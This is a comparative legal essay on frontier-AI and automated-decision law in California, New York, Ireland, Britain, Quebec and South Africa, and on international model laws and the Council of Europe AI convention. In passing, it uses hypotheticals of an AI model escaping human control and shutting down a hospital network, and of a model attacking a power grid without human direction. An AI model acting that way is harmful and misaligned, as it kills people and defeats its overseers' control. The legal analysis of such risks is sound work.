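California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some models adapted from them. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as a cyberattack or chemical weapon causing mass casualties. They would also have needed a written safety protocol, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

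Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, arguing that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, in *Empires of Exceptionalism*, argued instead that the bill failed because it drew on the EU AI Act and overlooked how Europe's problems differed from California's. In their view, Europe had reasons for a broad law that California did not share, such as competition between member states and a recent history of authoritarian government. This argument works better against Colorado's act than against SB 1047, which had little in common with the EU's list of high-risk uses and, as the two researchers acknowledge, dealt only with disasters.

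Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but counts later fine-tuning towards it. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. With each new model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses only internally.

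Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger to life, it must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, that is at most 0.01 percent of revenue, whereas the EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

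The legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care, the audits and the shutdown requirement. It moved the idea of care into the introductory findings, which state that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". Findings explain why a legislature acted and do not impose duties. A company therefore chooses its own precautions, and the state can penalise it for breaking its promises or failing to publish them.

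### New York and the wording it borrowed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025, after California's veto of SB 1047 and before SB 53 became law. Its text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed amendments with the legislature and signed the act that December. She thought the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one based on SB 53. The table compares the main terms of the four versions.

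| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | RAISE Act, as first passed | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm to prevent | "Critical harm": mass casualties or $500 million of damage | "Critical harm": 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as SB 53 |
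| Company's document | "Safety and security protocol" | "Safety and security protocol" | "Frontier AI framework" | Framework like SB 53's |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

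The term "safety and security protocol" passed from SB 1047 to New York's first bill and to early drafts of SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 recast the protocols as frontier AI frameworks, which apply only to large developers. New York dropped the old term six months later. The New York State Legislature also copied California's finding on due care almost word for word, changing a "but" to an "and". This is much clearer evidence of copying than the similar definitions in Vietnamese and Korean law.

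The threshold of 10²⁶ operations predates all these bills and comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. South Korea uses the same figure.

Advocacy groups also carried ideas between bills. The California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047.

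In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can write rules and enforce the act. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay fees to cover its costs, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Neither California nor Colorado has created a specialised, fee-funded regulator for its AI law.

Colorado's first act had less success as a model. Officials presented it to New Mexico's legislature in July 2024, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Legal family cannot explain which states adopt AI laws, because every state except Louisiana has a common law system. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) found that from 2018 to 2022, states under Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, and states with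 rising unemployment or inflation were less likely. Democrats controlled Colorado, California and New York when these statutes passed. But the study ends before ChatGPT made AI a national issue, and Colorado's replacement act had support from both parties.

No penalty under California's SB 53 is publicly known, although the law has been in force for 11 months. Violations may not become public, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Colorado's first act never took effect, and the new laws in Colorado and New York do not apply until January 2027.

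### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

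The EU AI Act defines systemic risk much more loosely. It covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on a model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and lists no causes.

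A model that escapes its developer's control and shuts down a hospital network, killing 60 people, would meet both definitions. A model used by millions of people that gives women slightly worse career advice could count as a systemic risk because it affects fundamental rights on a large scale, but it is not a catastrophic risk because no single incident kills anyone or destroys property. Three unrelated cyberattacks costing $400 million each would also fall below California's threshold, although they total $1.2 billion.

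*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that Gomez and others, in an earlier comparison of SB 53 with the EU Act, found no direct EU counterpart to "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". They also criticised the lack of any duty to report near misses and of any way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

The difference fits the traditional contrast between detailed common law statutes and broadly worded civil law codes. Politics explains it equally well, since Californian companies had attacked SB 1047 as vague and its successor, SB 53, had to satisfy the same governor. The mapping study also uses California's threshold to decide which countries have a frontier developer. According to estimates from July 2026, neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model that large, so SB 53 currently applies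 mainly to American companies and perhaps some Chinese ones.

### How the statutes affect negligence claims

None of these statutes gives the general public a new right to sue for damages, but a victim could still use one in an ordinary negligence claim, under a doctrine American courts call negligence per se. In California, breaking a statute creates a presumption of negligence if the violation caused the injury, the injury is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect.

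California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, so a developer that skips a test promised in its framework violates a statute. Otherwise, a company that ignores its own internal policy has not usually broken the law, though a jury may treat this as evidence of carelessness. The difference could matter if, for example, a developer promised an outside test of hacking ability before every release but skipped it, and its model then attacked a power grid without human direction, causing 80 deaths. The victims' families could argue that the violation creates a presumption of negligence. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, and no court is known to have decided the point. The families would also have to show that the test would have revealed the danger.

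The argument would not help in a case like Garcia's suit over her son's suicide, because SB 53 is meant to prevent disasters, not individual deaths. Colorado's chatbot statute would be more useful there because it directly addresses suicide. Colorado's 2024 act was less promising for claimants because, under its terms, it did not provide "the basis for" private suits over violations.

Similar reasoning appears outside the common law. Under the German Civil Code, a person who culpably breaks a statute intended to protect others must compensate those injured by the breach. The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a similar presumption for products that break safety rules.

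Violating a statute helps victims prove negligence much more than complying with it helps a company defend itself. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* sets out the general American rule that a company can obey a statute and still be negligent if a reasonable company would have done more. Colorado's 2024 act gave compliant companies a presumption of reasonable care only when the attorney general sued, and its 2026 act says explicitly that compliance is no defence under other laws. Complying with SB 53 should count for less than complying with an ordinary safety regulation, because the company writes the framework itself and can comply by promising little and doing it, even if that falls short of reasonable care.

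This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, because a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer can later quote any precise promise. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects and making developers publish their reasons for material changes within 30 days, but it sets no minimum level of safety. Customers, investors and journalists can compare the published frameworks, which gives developers some reason to be specific.

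### Federal efforts to override state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits by the Department of Justice and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order cannot itself override a state statute, so the department has to persuade a court that the statute violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, as it tried to do in Colorado.

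The administration also wants Congress to replace the state laws with a single federal law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, still described this as an aim in summer 2026, and Congress is not known to have passed such a law since.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI systems are sold nationally and that 50 sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small companies. Even the officials responsible for Colorado's act agreed that a patchwork "poses significant challenges" and said they hoped to encourage a national framework. State laws also raise a democratic objection, because a demanding law in California can determine what companies offer in Texas, where nobody voted for it. This is the de facto Brussels effect within one country. The federal government also has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could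 help someone build a weapon.

Opponents reply that Congress has no comprehensive AI law to replace the state laws, so pre-emption alone would leave a gap. States have long been responsible for consumer protection and injury claims, and they can correct their mistakes, as Colorado did before its act affected anyone. California's position is not entirely consistent with this argument, since SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk that its cities and counties adopted from 2025 on.

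The burden of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much they differ, and for frontier models they now differ little. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet New York's deadline and California's usual one, and the same framework should largely satisfy both states. Neither state imposes its main duties on the small companies that supporters of pre-emption worry about. The case for pre-emption is stronger for laws on automated decisions, because thousands of employers, lenders and landlords would have to learn each state's rules, and no two states have yet agreed on a common text.

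The effect of any federal statute would depend on its wording. Congress can override judge-made duties as well as state statutes, as it has for some medical devices. A ban limited to state laws that regulate AI specifically would end SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave a negligence or product liability claim like Garcia's intact. A broader ban could end those claims too, and companies that complied with federal rules would then have a protection that none of the three states has offered.

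## Ireland, Quebec and South Africa

Almost all American states share both a legal family and a federal government, so comparing their AI statutes cannot separate the effect of legal family from that of political membership. Ireland, Quebec and South Africa are more useful for this. Ireland has a common law system but belongs to the EU. Quebec has a civil code, while the other Canadian provinces have the common law. South Africa combines Roman-Dutch private law with binding precedent on the English model.

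### The AI Act in an Irish court

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so unlike the Product Liability Directive, it applies in every member state without being copied into national law. Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a digest for members of the Irish parliament, that the AI Act's duties on providers and deployers are "already in Irish law".

However, a regulation does not supply inspectors, so the government introduced the bill in June 2026. Its 139 sections add no duties for businesses. The bill establishes an independent AI Office of Ireland to coordinate enforcement and creates a system of fines and criminal penalties. Established regulators, such as the Central Bank, supervise AI in their own sectors. Ireland had named these regulators in July 2025, but they needed national legislation to supervise anyone, according to *A deep dive into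 the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, an overview by the Irish law firm Matheson.

Ireland's constitution also affects how the regulators can punish. It reserves the administration of justice to the courts, except for limited functions, so Irish statutes that allow large fines usually involve a separate adjudicator and a judge. The bill likewise provides for independent adjudication and court oversight.

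The bill is now law, according to the President of Ireland's news release *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. The government has appointed the new office's chairwoman and board, The Irish Times reported on 5 August in *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). No Irish fine under the AI Act is publicly known. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, so for now the regulators can enforce little beyond the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

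Irish judges also have to adjust to the way EU law is interpreted. They traditionally start with the ordinary meaning of a statute's words. Under the Interpretation Act 2005, they can prefer the legislature's plain intention if the words are ambiguous or absurd when read literally, but not when a provision imposes a penalty. EU terms usually have an "autonomous" meaning, one that does not depend on any country's law. Judges work it out from the wording, context and purpose, and all 24 language versions count equally. The two methods have grown closer since 2022, when Ireland's Supreme Court held that judges should consider a provision's context from the outset.

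The method matters for interpreting the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider the risks of such misuse. Suppose a hospital uses the invented system on children, although the supplier states that it is only for adults. An Irish lawyer would recognise the words "reasonably foreseeable" from negligence, where decades of Irish and English cases explain them. An Irish judge cannot simply apply those cases, because the Act has its own definition of the phrase, which must mean the same in Dublin as in Lisbon.

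A judge who is unsure can refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Ireland's Supreme Court normally has to refer it, unless the answer is obvious or the Court of Justice has already given one. A reply usually takes more than a year and binds courts in all 27 member states. Under the common law, lower Irish courts would have to follow the Supreme Court's reading of the AI Act until the Court of Justice ruled otherwise.

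Ireland's AI safety rules follow those of its trade bloc because EU law requires it. Legal family and language still matter in a negligence claim over an AI system those rules cover. Siems's citation counts suggest that an Irish judge would probably look to British judgments first.

### Britain outside the bloc

The United Kingdom shares Ireland's legal family and language, but it left the EU in 2020 and has no general AI statute. Since 2023 its governments have asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles under the laws they already enforce. Ireland also relies mainly on existing regulators, but unlike British ones, they have a list of AI duties to enforce. The hospital system might have to meet British rules on medical devices, but no British law requires all high-risk systems to have representative data.

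Britain's specialised body, the AI Security Institute, was founded in 2023 and tests the most capable models. It is not a regulator, and companies give it access voluntarily. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in this arrangement. The state cannot demand access to a model, require developers to report incidents or stop a dangerous release. The committee recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, along with targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm would be closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to the published frameworks that SB 53 requires.

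The UK government has not accepted the case for a general statute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee on human rights called for one in September, and that the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. That month Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

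Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the latest plans on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. When a committee of senior MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. The government has no timetable for a bill. The urgency came partly from the AI Security Institute, which warned in a letter Burnham read to the committee that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it (quoted in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

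Binding AI rules may arrive sooner through a cybersecurity law. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers data centres and essential services such as energy, water and health, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow.

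Smith's critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), explains how far the amendment could reach. Even an American or Chinese developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test the model and penalise it for refusing. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine such broad powers. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), but the bill had not become law by the end of the month.

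Britain still faces delays in AI model releases after leaving the EU. Smith cites GovAI research finding that, relative to the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. The figures do not show how much of this the law caused in either place.

### Four versions of a rule on automated decisions

Quebec and South Africa have no general AI statute either, but both have a rule, taken from Europe, on decisions that software makes alone. The rule began with a 1978 French statute that banned basing decisions about a person's behaviour only on an automated profile. The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a version of the ban to all member states. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept it as Article 22. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in 2025.

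| | Decisions covered | Default | What the person can demand | Highest administrative fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland (EU GDPR) | Fully automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Banned, except with a legal basis, explicit consent or contractual need | Information on the logic, human intervention, a chance to contest | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover |
| United Kingdom, since the 2025 act | No meaningful human involvement, with legal or similarly significant effects | Allowed, with limits for sensitive data | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover |
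| Quebec | Any fully automated decision based on personal information | Allowed | Notice, reasons, correction of data, a chance to comment to an employee | C$10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover |
| South Africa | Fully automated, based on a profile, with legal or substantial effects | Banned, except for some contracts or under a law or code with safeguards | Information on the logic, a chance to comment | R10 million |

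Where the table gives a percentage, the higher of the two figures applies.

Under all four versions, the rule may not apply if a nurse looks at the hospital system's ranking before deciding whom to treat, because the decision is then not fully automated. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The judgment binds Irish courts, but courts in London, Montreal and Johannesburg can treat it only as persuasive. The four versions also don't require anyone to test the system on children.

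### Quebec's Law 25

Quebec passed Law 25 in 2021 and brought it into force in stages until 2024. Most of it amends the province's 1993 privacy statute for businesses. Under its opening section, that statute sets detailed rules for exercising the privacy rights in the Civil Code. This link to the code is typical of the civil law, but the content Law 25 added is largely European.

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman's loan application without any employee involved. In Quebec, the bank must tell her by the time it announces the decision that it was fully automated. If she asks, it must disclose the personal information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the result. She can also put her case to an employee who is able to review the decision. In Ireland, the bank would first need one of the GDPR's grounds for automating the decision. Quebec requires no such grounds, but its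 rule is wider in that it also covers minor decisions.

Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can impose the fines in the table, and courts can impose higher ones for some offences. Someone injured by an intentional or grossly careless violation can also sue, and the court must then award at least C$1,000 in punitive damages.

The regulator has mostly issued orders rather than fines in its AI cases. In 2022 it ruled that a school authority's tool for predicting which pupils would drop out created new personal information, so privacy rules applied to the predictions as well as to the data behind them. In 2025 it stopped the supermarket chain Metro from using facial recognition without customers' express consent to spot shoplifters. Neither case depended on the rule about automated decisions, and no fine for breaking that rule is publicly known.

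The federal privacy statute for businesses, which applies in most other provinces, has no equivalent rule. In June 2022 the federal government proposed Bill C-27, which included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2026) describes the act as a risk-based framework that would have required "high-impact" systems to meet safety and human rights standards, with criminal penalties for reckless use. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. In February 2026 members of a House of Commons committee questioned the federal AI minister about future regulation, but no replacement AI statute is known to have passed. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 staff must disclose in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants.

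Canada's federal Bill C-27 would also have given people a right to an explanation of important automated decisions. Parliament, which mostly represents common law provinces, was therefore moving in the same direction as Quebec, and the bill failed for reasons unrelated to legal family. This makes the contrast between Quebec and the rest of Canada weaker evidence than it first appears for the theory that civil law jurisdictions regulate in advance while common law ones wait for lawsuits such as Moffatt's against Air Canada.

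Quebec had other reasons to look to Europe. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities reviewed Quebec's privacy law to see whether personal data could flow there freely, and asked for improvements. In 2019 the financial group Desjardins disclosed a data leak that eventually affected 9.7 million people, which made reform urgent. Quebec's legislators can also read European law and commentary in French. Because Quebec shares a language and a legal family with France, its case alone cannot show which mattered more. The EU's influence is easier to establish, since Quebec's fines of 2 and 4 percent of turnover match the GDPR's.

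### South Africa's section 71

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, passed in 2013, contains a rule much closer to the European original. Section 71 bars decisions based solely on automated profiling of, for example, a person's work, creditworthiness, health or conduct, if they have legal consequences for the person or affect them "to a substantial degree". The rule does not apply to a decision connected with a contract if the person got what they asked for or the company took suitable steps to protect their interests. Those steps must include giving the person a chance to comment and enough information about the system's logic. A bank that automatically refuses a loan would have to provide both.

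The exceptions come from the 1995 directive, but some of the wording seems to come from Dutch law. The directive refers to a "controller" and to decisions that "significantly" affect someone. The South African act uses "responsible party" and "to a substantial degree", as does the English translation of the Dutch data protection act of 2000. South African lawyers have long consulted Dutch authorities on private law, so legal family may have influenced which European version the drafters used. But the rule came from the EU, and the English translation probably made the Dutch version easier to copy.

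By the time section 71 took effect in July 2020, the EU had replaced the directive with the GDPR, which added an explicit right to have a human intervene. The South African act lacks that right. Unlike the EU's rule, which protects only people, section 71 also covers companies, so a small business refused credit by software can rely on it.

No reported judgment is known to have applied section 71. Companies can avoid it by having an employee approve the result, and the exception for contracts covers much automated lending. The Information Regulator, which enforces the act, fined the justice department R5 million in 2023 for ignoring an order that followed a cyberattack, but that case concerned security. If section 71 reaches a court, the constitution allows judges to consider foreign law, so the 2023 ruling on credit scores could be persuasive. A Johannesburg judge has already quoted an English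 decision at length in *Northbound*, the case about invented citations.

Product liability is better evidence of how the mixed system works. In 2003 a woman whose arm was paralysed after surgery asked South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal to hold the maker of her anaesthetic strictly liable. The court's precedents bind lower courts, so it could have created the rule, as California's court did in Greenman's case. It declined and left the choice to Parliament, which enacted strict liability in the Consumer Protection Act of 2008. The act's definition of goods includes software and data, a step the EU did not take until 2024. A person harmed by a defective AI system would therefore have a statutory claim that does not depend on fault, as well as a negligence claim under Roman-Dutch principles.

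South Africa appears to have no final national AI policy yet. The communications department published a framework in 2024, and in April 2026 the government released a draft policy for public comment. The minister withdrew it the same month, reportedly because journalists had found that some of its academic sources did not exist. Without a final policy, a company deploying AI in South Africa must still work mainly from the data protection act, the consumer act and the ordinary law of negligence.

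## Model laws and the Council of Europe convention on AI

Quebec and South Africa adapted a rule that European legislatures had written for their own countries. International bodies also write texts for countries of any legal family. In 2024 the UN trade law commission, UNCITRAL, finished a model law on contracts made by software, and the Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI.

### A model law for contracts made by software

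Companies increasingly let software place orders, set prices and accept offers without anyone approving each step. Contract law in every legal family is based on agreement between people or companies. A court may have to decide whether an unsupervised program can make a binding contract, and whom that contract binds. The Model Law on Automated Contracting addresses these questions in ten short articles.

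Suppose the invented hospital also uses AI software to buy surgical gloves. It normally orders 1,000 boxes a month at $8 each. One night the software orders 100,000, and the supplier's software accepts the order.

Under Article 5, the contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the order. Article 7 then attributes the order to a person. If the two sides have agreed on a procedure for this, for example in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies. Otherwise the order is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) describes this as the person with the strongest link to the action, taking into account who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. Here that is the hospital, even if another company runs the software. It cannot escape attribution merely because the order was unexpected.

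Attribution does not settle whether the hospital must pay $800,000 instead of $8,000, because the model law leaves the consequences to other rules. One of these is Article 8, which countries may leave out. It stops the supplier from relying on the order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hospital did not expect it. A supplier that had received orders for 1,000 boxes for five years should probably have known that the hospital did not expect this one. A new supplier with no earlier orders to compare could probably enforce it.

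These articles would probably have led to the same result in the Hangzhou chatbot case, but for a different reason. The Chinese court held that software cannot make a binding promise. Under the model law, the promise of 100,000 yuan could count as the company's own, but the user could not rely on it because no sensible person would think the company expected its chatbot to make it. Article 10 covers the kind of argument Air Canada made, since it provides that a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking the law merely because it used an automated system.

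The model law contains no duty to test AI systems or make them safe. It leaves statutes such as the EU AI Act untouched.

### Wording for every legal family

The drafters avoided words with a local meaning and words that imply software has a will of its own. The text does not use "artificial intelligence", "autonomous" or "decision". It does not define "enforceability", because countries understand the term differently. The other "rules of law" it preserves include judge-made law as well as statutes.

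The drafters made clauses optional where governments disagreed. One such clause declares that contracts performed by software, such as those that pay out automatically, are valid. Their validity was in doubt in some legal systems, but in others the clause seemed unnecessary and even harmful, because it might imply that the contracts would otherwise be invalid. Article 8 is also optional, because its special rule on unexpected actions could interfere with national contract law.

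The drafters also dropped a rule on how to determine what a party knew or intended when its software acted. Singapore's highest court had faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. It looked at what the programmer knew and believed when writing the software. The drafters considered a similar idea, that a system's design can reveal its user's state of mind, but left the matter to judges because national rules varied so much.

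The drawback of this caution is that two countries could enact identical texts and reach different results, as Legrand would expect. If a country leaves out Article 8, its ordinary law on mistakes applies to the glove case. A German buyer can often cancel a mistaken order but must compensate the seller for losses from having relied on it. An English buyer can generally escape only if the seller knew, or perhaps should have known, of the mistake. Article 3 is meant to limit such differences by directing judges to consider the law's international origin and the need for uniformity. UNCITRAL adds that decisions from other enacting countries may be particularly relevant. But no international court can settle disagreements between national courts, as the Court of Justice can for the EU.

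### Who has enacted them

No country is known to have enacted UNCITRAL's 2024 model law. The 1 September overview of who has adopted UNCITRAL's texts (UNCITRAL, 2026) does not yet have a column for it.

Mauritius has a mixed legal system, with a French-style civil code and largely English public law. Its *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* provides that a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed the individual actions of an "automated message system", a term from a 2005 UN convention. The act has no general rule attributing a system's actions to its user. Its sections on electronic trade documents follow an UNCITRAL model law and show how a neutral text can get around a legal family's concepts. The common law traditionally holds that a person can possess only physical things, so the act accepts exclusive control of an electronic record in place of possession.

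Mauritius also belongs to the Commonwealth, whose members mostly have common law systems. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025) combines UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce, including automated contracting. The Cambridge International Law Journal reports that the new model law replaces a 2002 Commonwealth model law. A text meant to suit every legal family may therefore reach common law countries in a version drafted mainly for them.

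The 2024 law has gone two years without an enactment, which does not yet mean it has failed. Singapore was the first country to enact UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, in 1998. That law established that a document is not invalid merely because it is electronic. The UN General Assembly wanted it to be acceptable to countries with different legal systems, and it largely was. UNCITRAL's guide to the 2024 law puts the number of states that have enacted the 1996 law at over 90, while an undated UNCITRAL status page lists 88, or 171 jurisdictions counting places such as the Australian states separately. The enacting states include France, Mexico, Colombia and China, as well as India, Australia and Ireland.

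These figures include laws only "influenced by" the model, so they overstate how uniform the law has become. They also leave out countries that reached the same result another way. Germany is not on the list, but an EU directive of 2000 requires member states to allow electronic contracts. In Canada, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, every jurisdiction except Quebec adopted the 1996 law through a common uniform act. Quebec wrote its own version. Quebec's legal family affected the form of its statute more than whether it adopted the rule.

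A model law on AI safety would probably achieve less than the 1996 law. UNCITRAL describes its electronic commerce texts as enabling rather than regulating. A government needs no inspectors to recognise electronic contracts, and few companies have a reason to object. A duty to test AI systems would cost companies money and need a regulator to enforce it. Countries may also wait before enacting the 2024 law separately, because UNCITRAL plans to consolidate its electronic commerce texts and do further work on automated contracting, according to eTrade for all.

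### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. It binds states, not companies. A country that ratifies it must:

- apply principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability to AI systems
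- have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and consider whether some uses need a ban
- give people effective remedies when an AI system violates their human rights, with enough information to contest its use
- provide independent oversight and report regularly to the other parties

These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention's rules on risk would cover the hospital's triage system in every member country if the hospital were public, but a private hospital might face only the measures its government considered appropriate. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

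States can meet their duties under the convention through legislation, administrative measures or other means, so it suits both a country with a detailed AI statute and one that relies on existing regulators and courts. That flexibility also makes breaches hard to establish, and the convention creates no court and no fines.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. By late 2025 more than a dozen states and the EU had signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but apparently none had ratified it. It is not known to have entered into force since.

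Few regions outside Europe helped write the convention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the text were Latin American, and none were African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

### Did the EU steer the convention?

Almada and Radu, who wrote before the negotiations ended, argued that the EU was pushing the convention towards its AI Act. In November 2022 the EU's member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate for the Union. Its draft instructions were to seek a risk-based approach fully compatible with the Act, and an important role for technical standards and certification. The Act's rules depend on a system's risk level, but the draft convention of December 2023 applied its principles to all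 AI systems within its scope, with risk assessed afterwards.

They thought the convention could make up for the EU AI Act's weak protection of fundamental rights only if it remained different from the Act. An EU-style treaty would repeat the Act's weaknesses and remove a potential rival to it as a global model.

The instructions are better evidence of what the EU wanted than of what it got. The final convention still states general principles and does not require certification. Press reports attributed the choice on private companies mainly to pressure from the United States, while the Commission reportedly wanted companies covered. The EU did obtain a clause under which its members apply EU law among themselves. It plans to implement the convention through the AI Act and other EU laws, so the convention will change little in Ireland.

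The Council of Europe convention could matter more outside the EU. In February 2025 the government of Switzerland, a civil law country, decided to ratify the convention and adapt Swiss law to it instead of copying the AI Act. The government planned to apply the convention's duties mainly to public authorities.

### A model law for former Soviet countries

The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) brings together delegates from the parliaments of Russia and other former Soviet republics. In April 2025 it adopted a model law on AI technologies. Belarusian researchers helped draft the law, and no member state is known to have enacted it.

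Kazakhstan, a CIS member, passed an AI statute in November 2025. It sorts systems by risk and bans some uses, much as the EU Act does. Its drafters had started work before the CIS assembly adopted its model law, so that model is unlikely to be the main source.

The assembly had more success in the 1990s with a model civil code, which Belarus, Kazakhstan and several other members followed closely. Those countries shared a legal past, their lawyers could read Russian, and they urgently needed to replace Soviet codes. An AI statute is less urgent, and legislators now have many other models to choose from.

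### The American and European law institutes

In October 2024 the American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI. The institute usually restates case law, as it did for strict product liability, but judges had decided too few AI cases for that, so it chose to write "principles" instead. It writes restatements mainly for courts and principles mainly for legislatures, agencies and companies, though courts can also use principles where the law is new. The institute is not known to have finished the AI principles.

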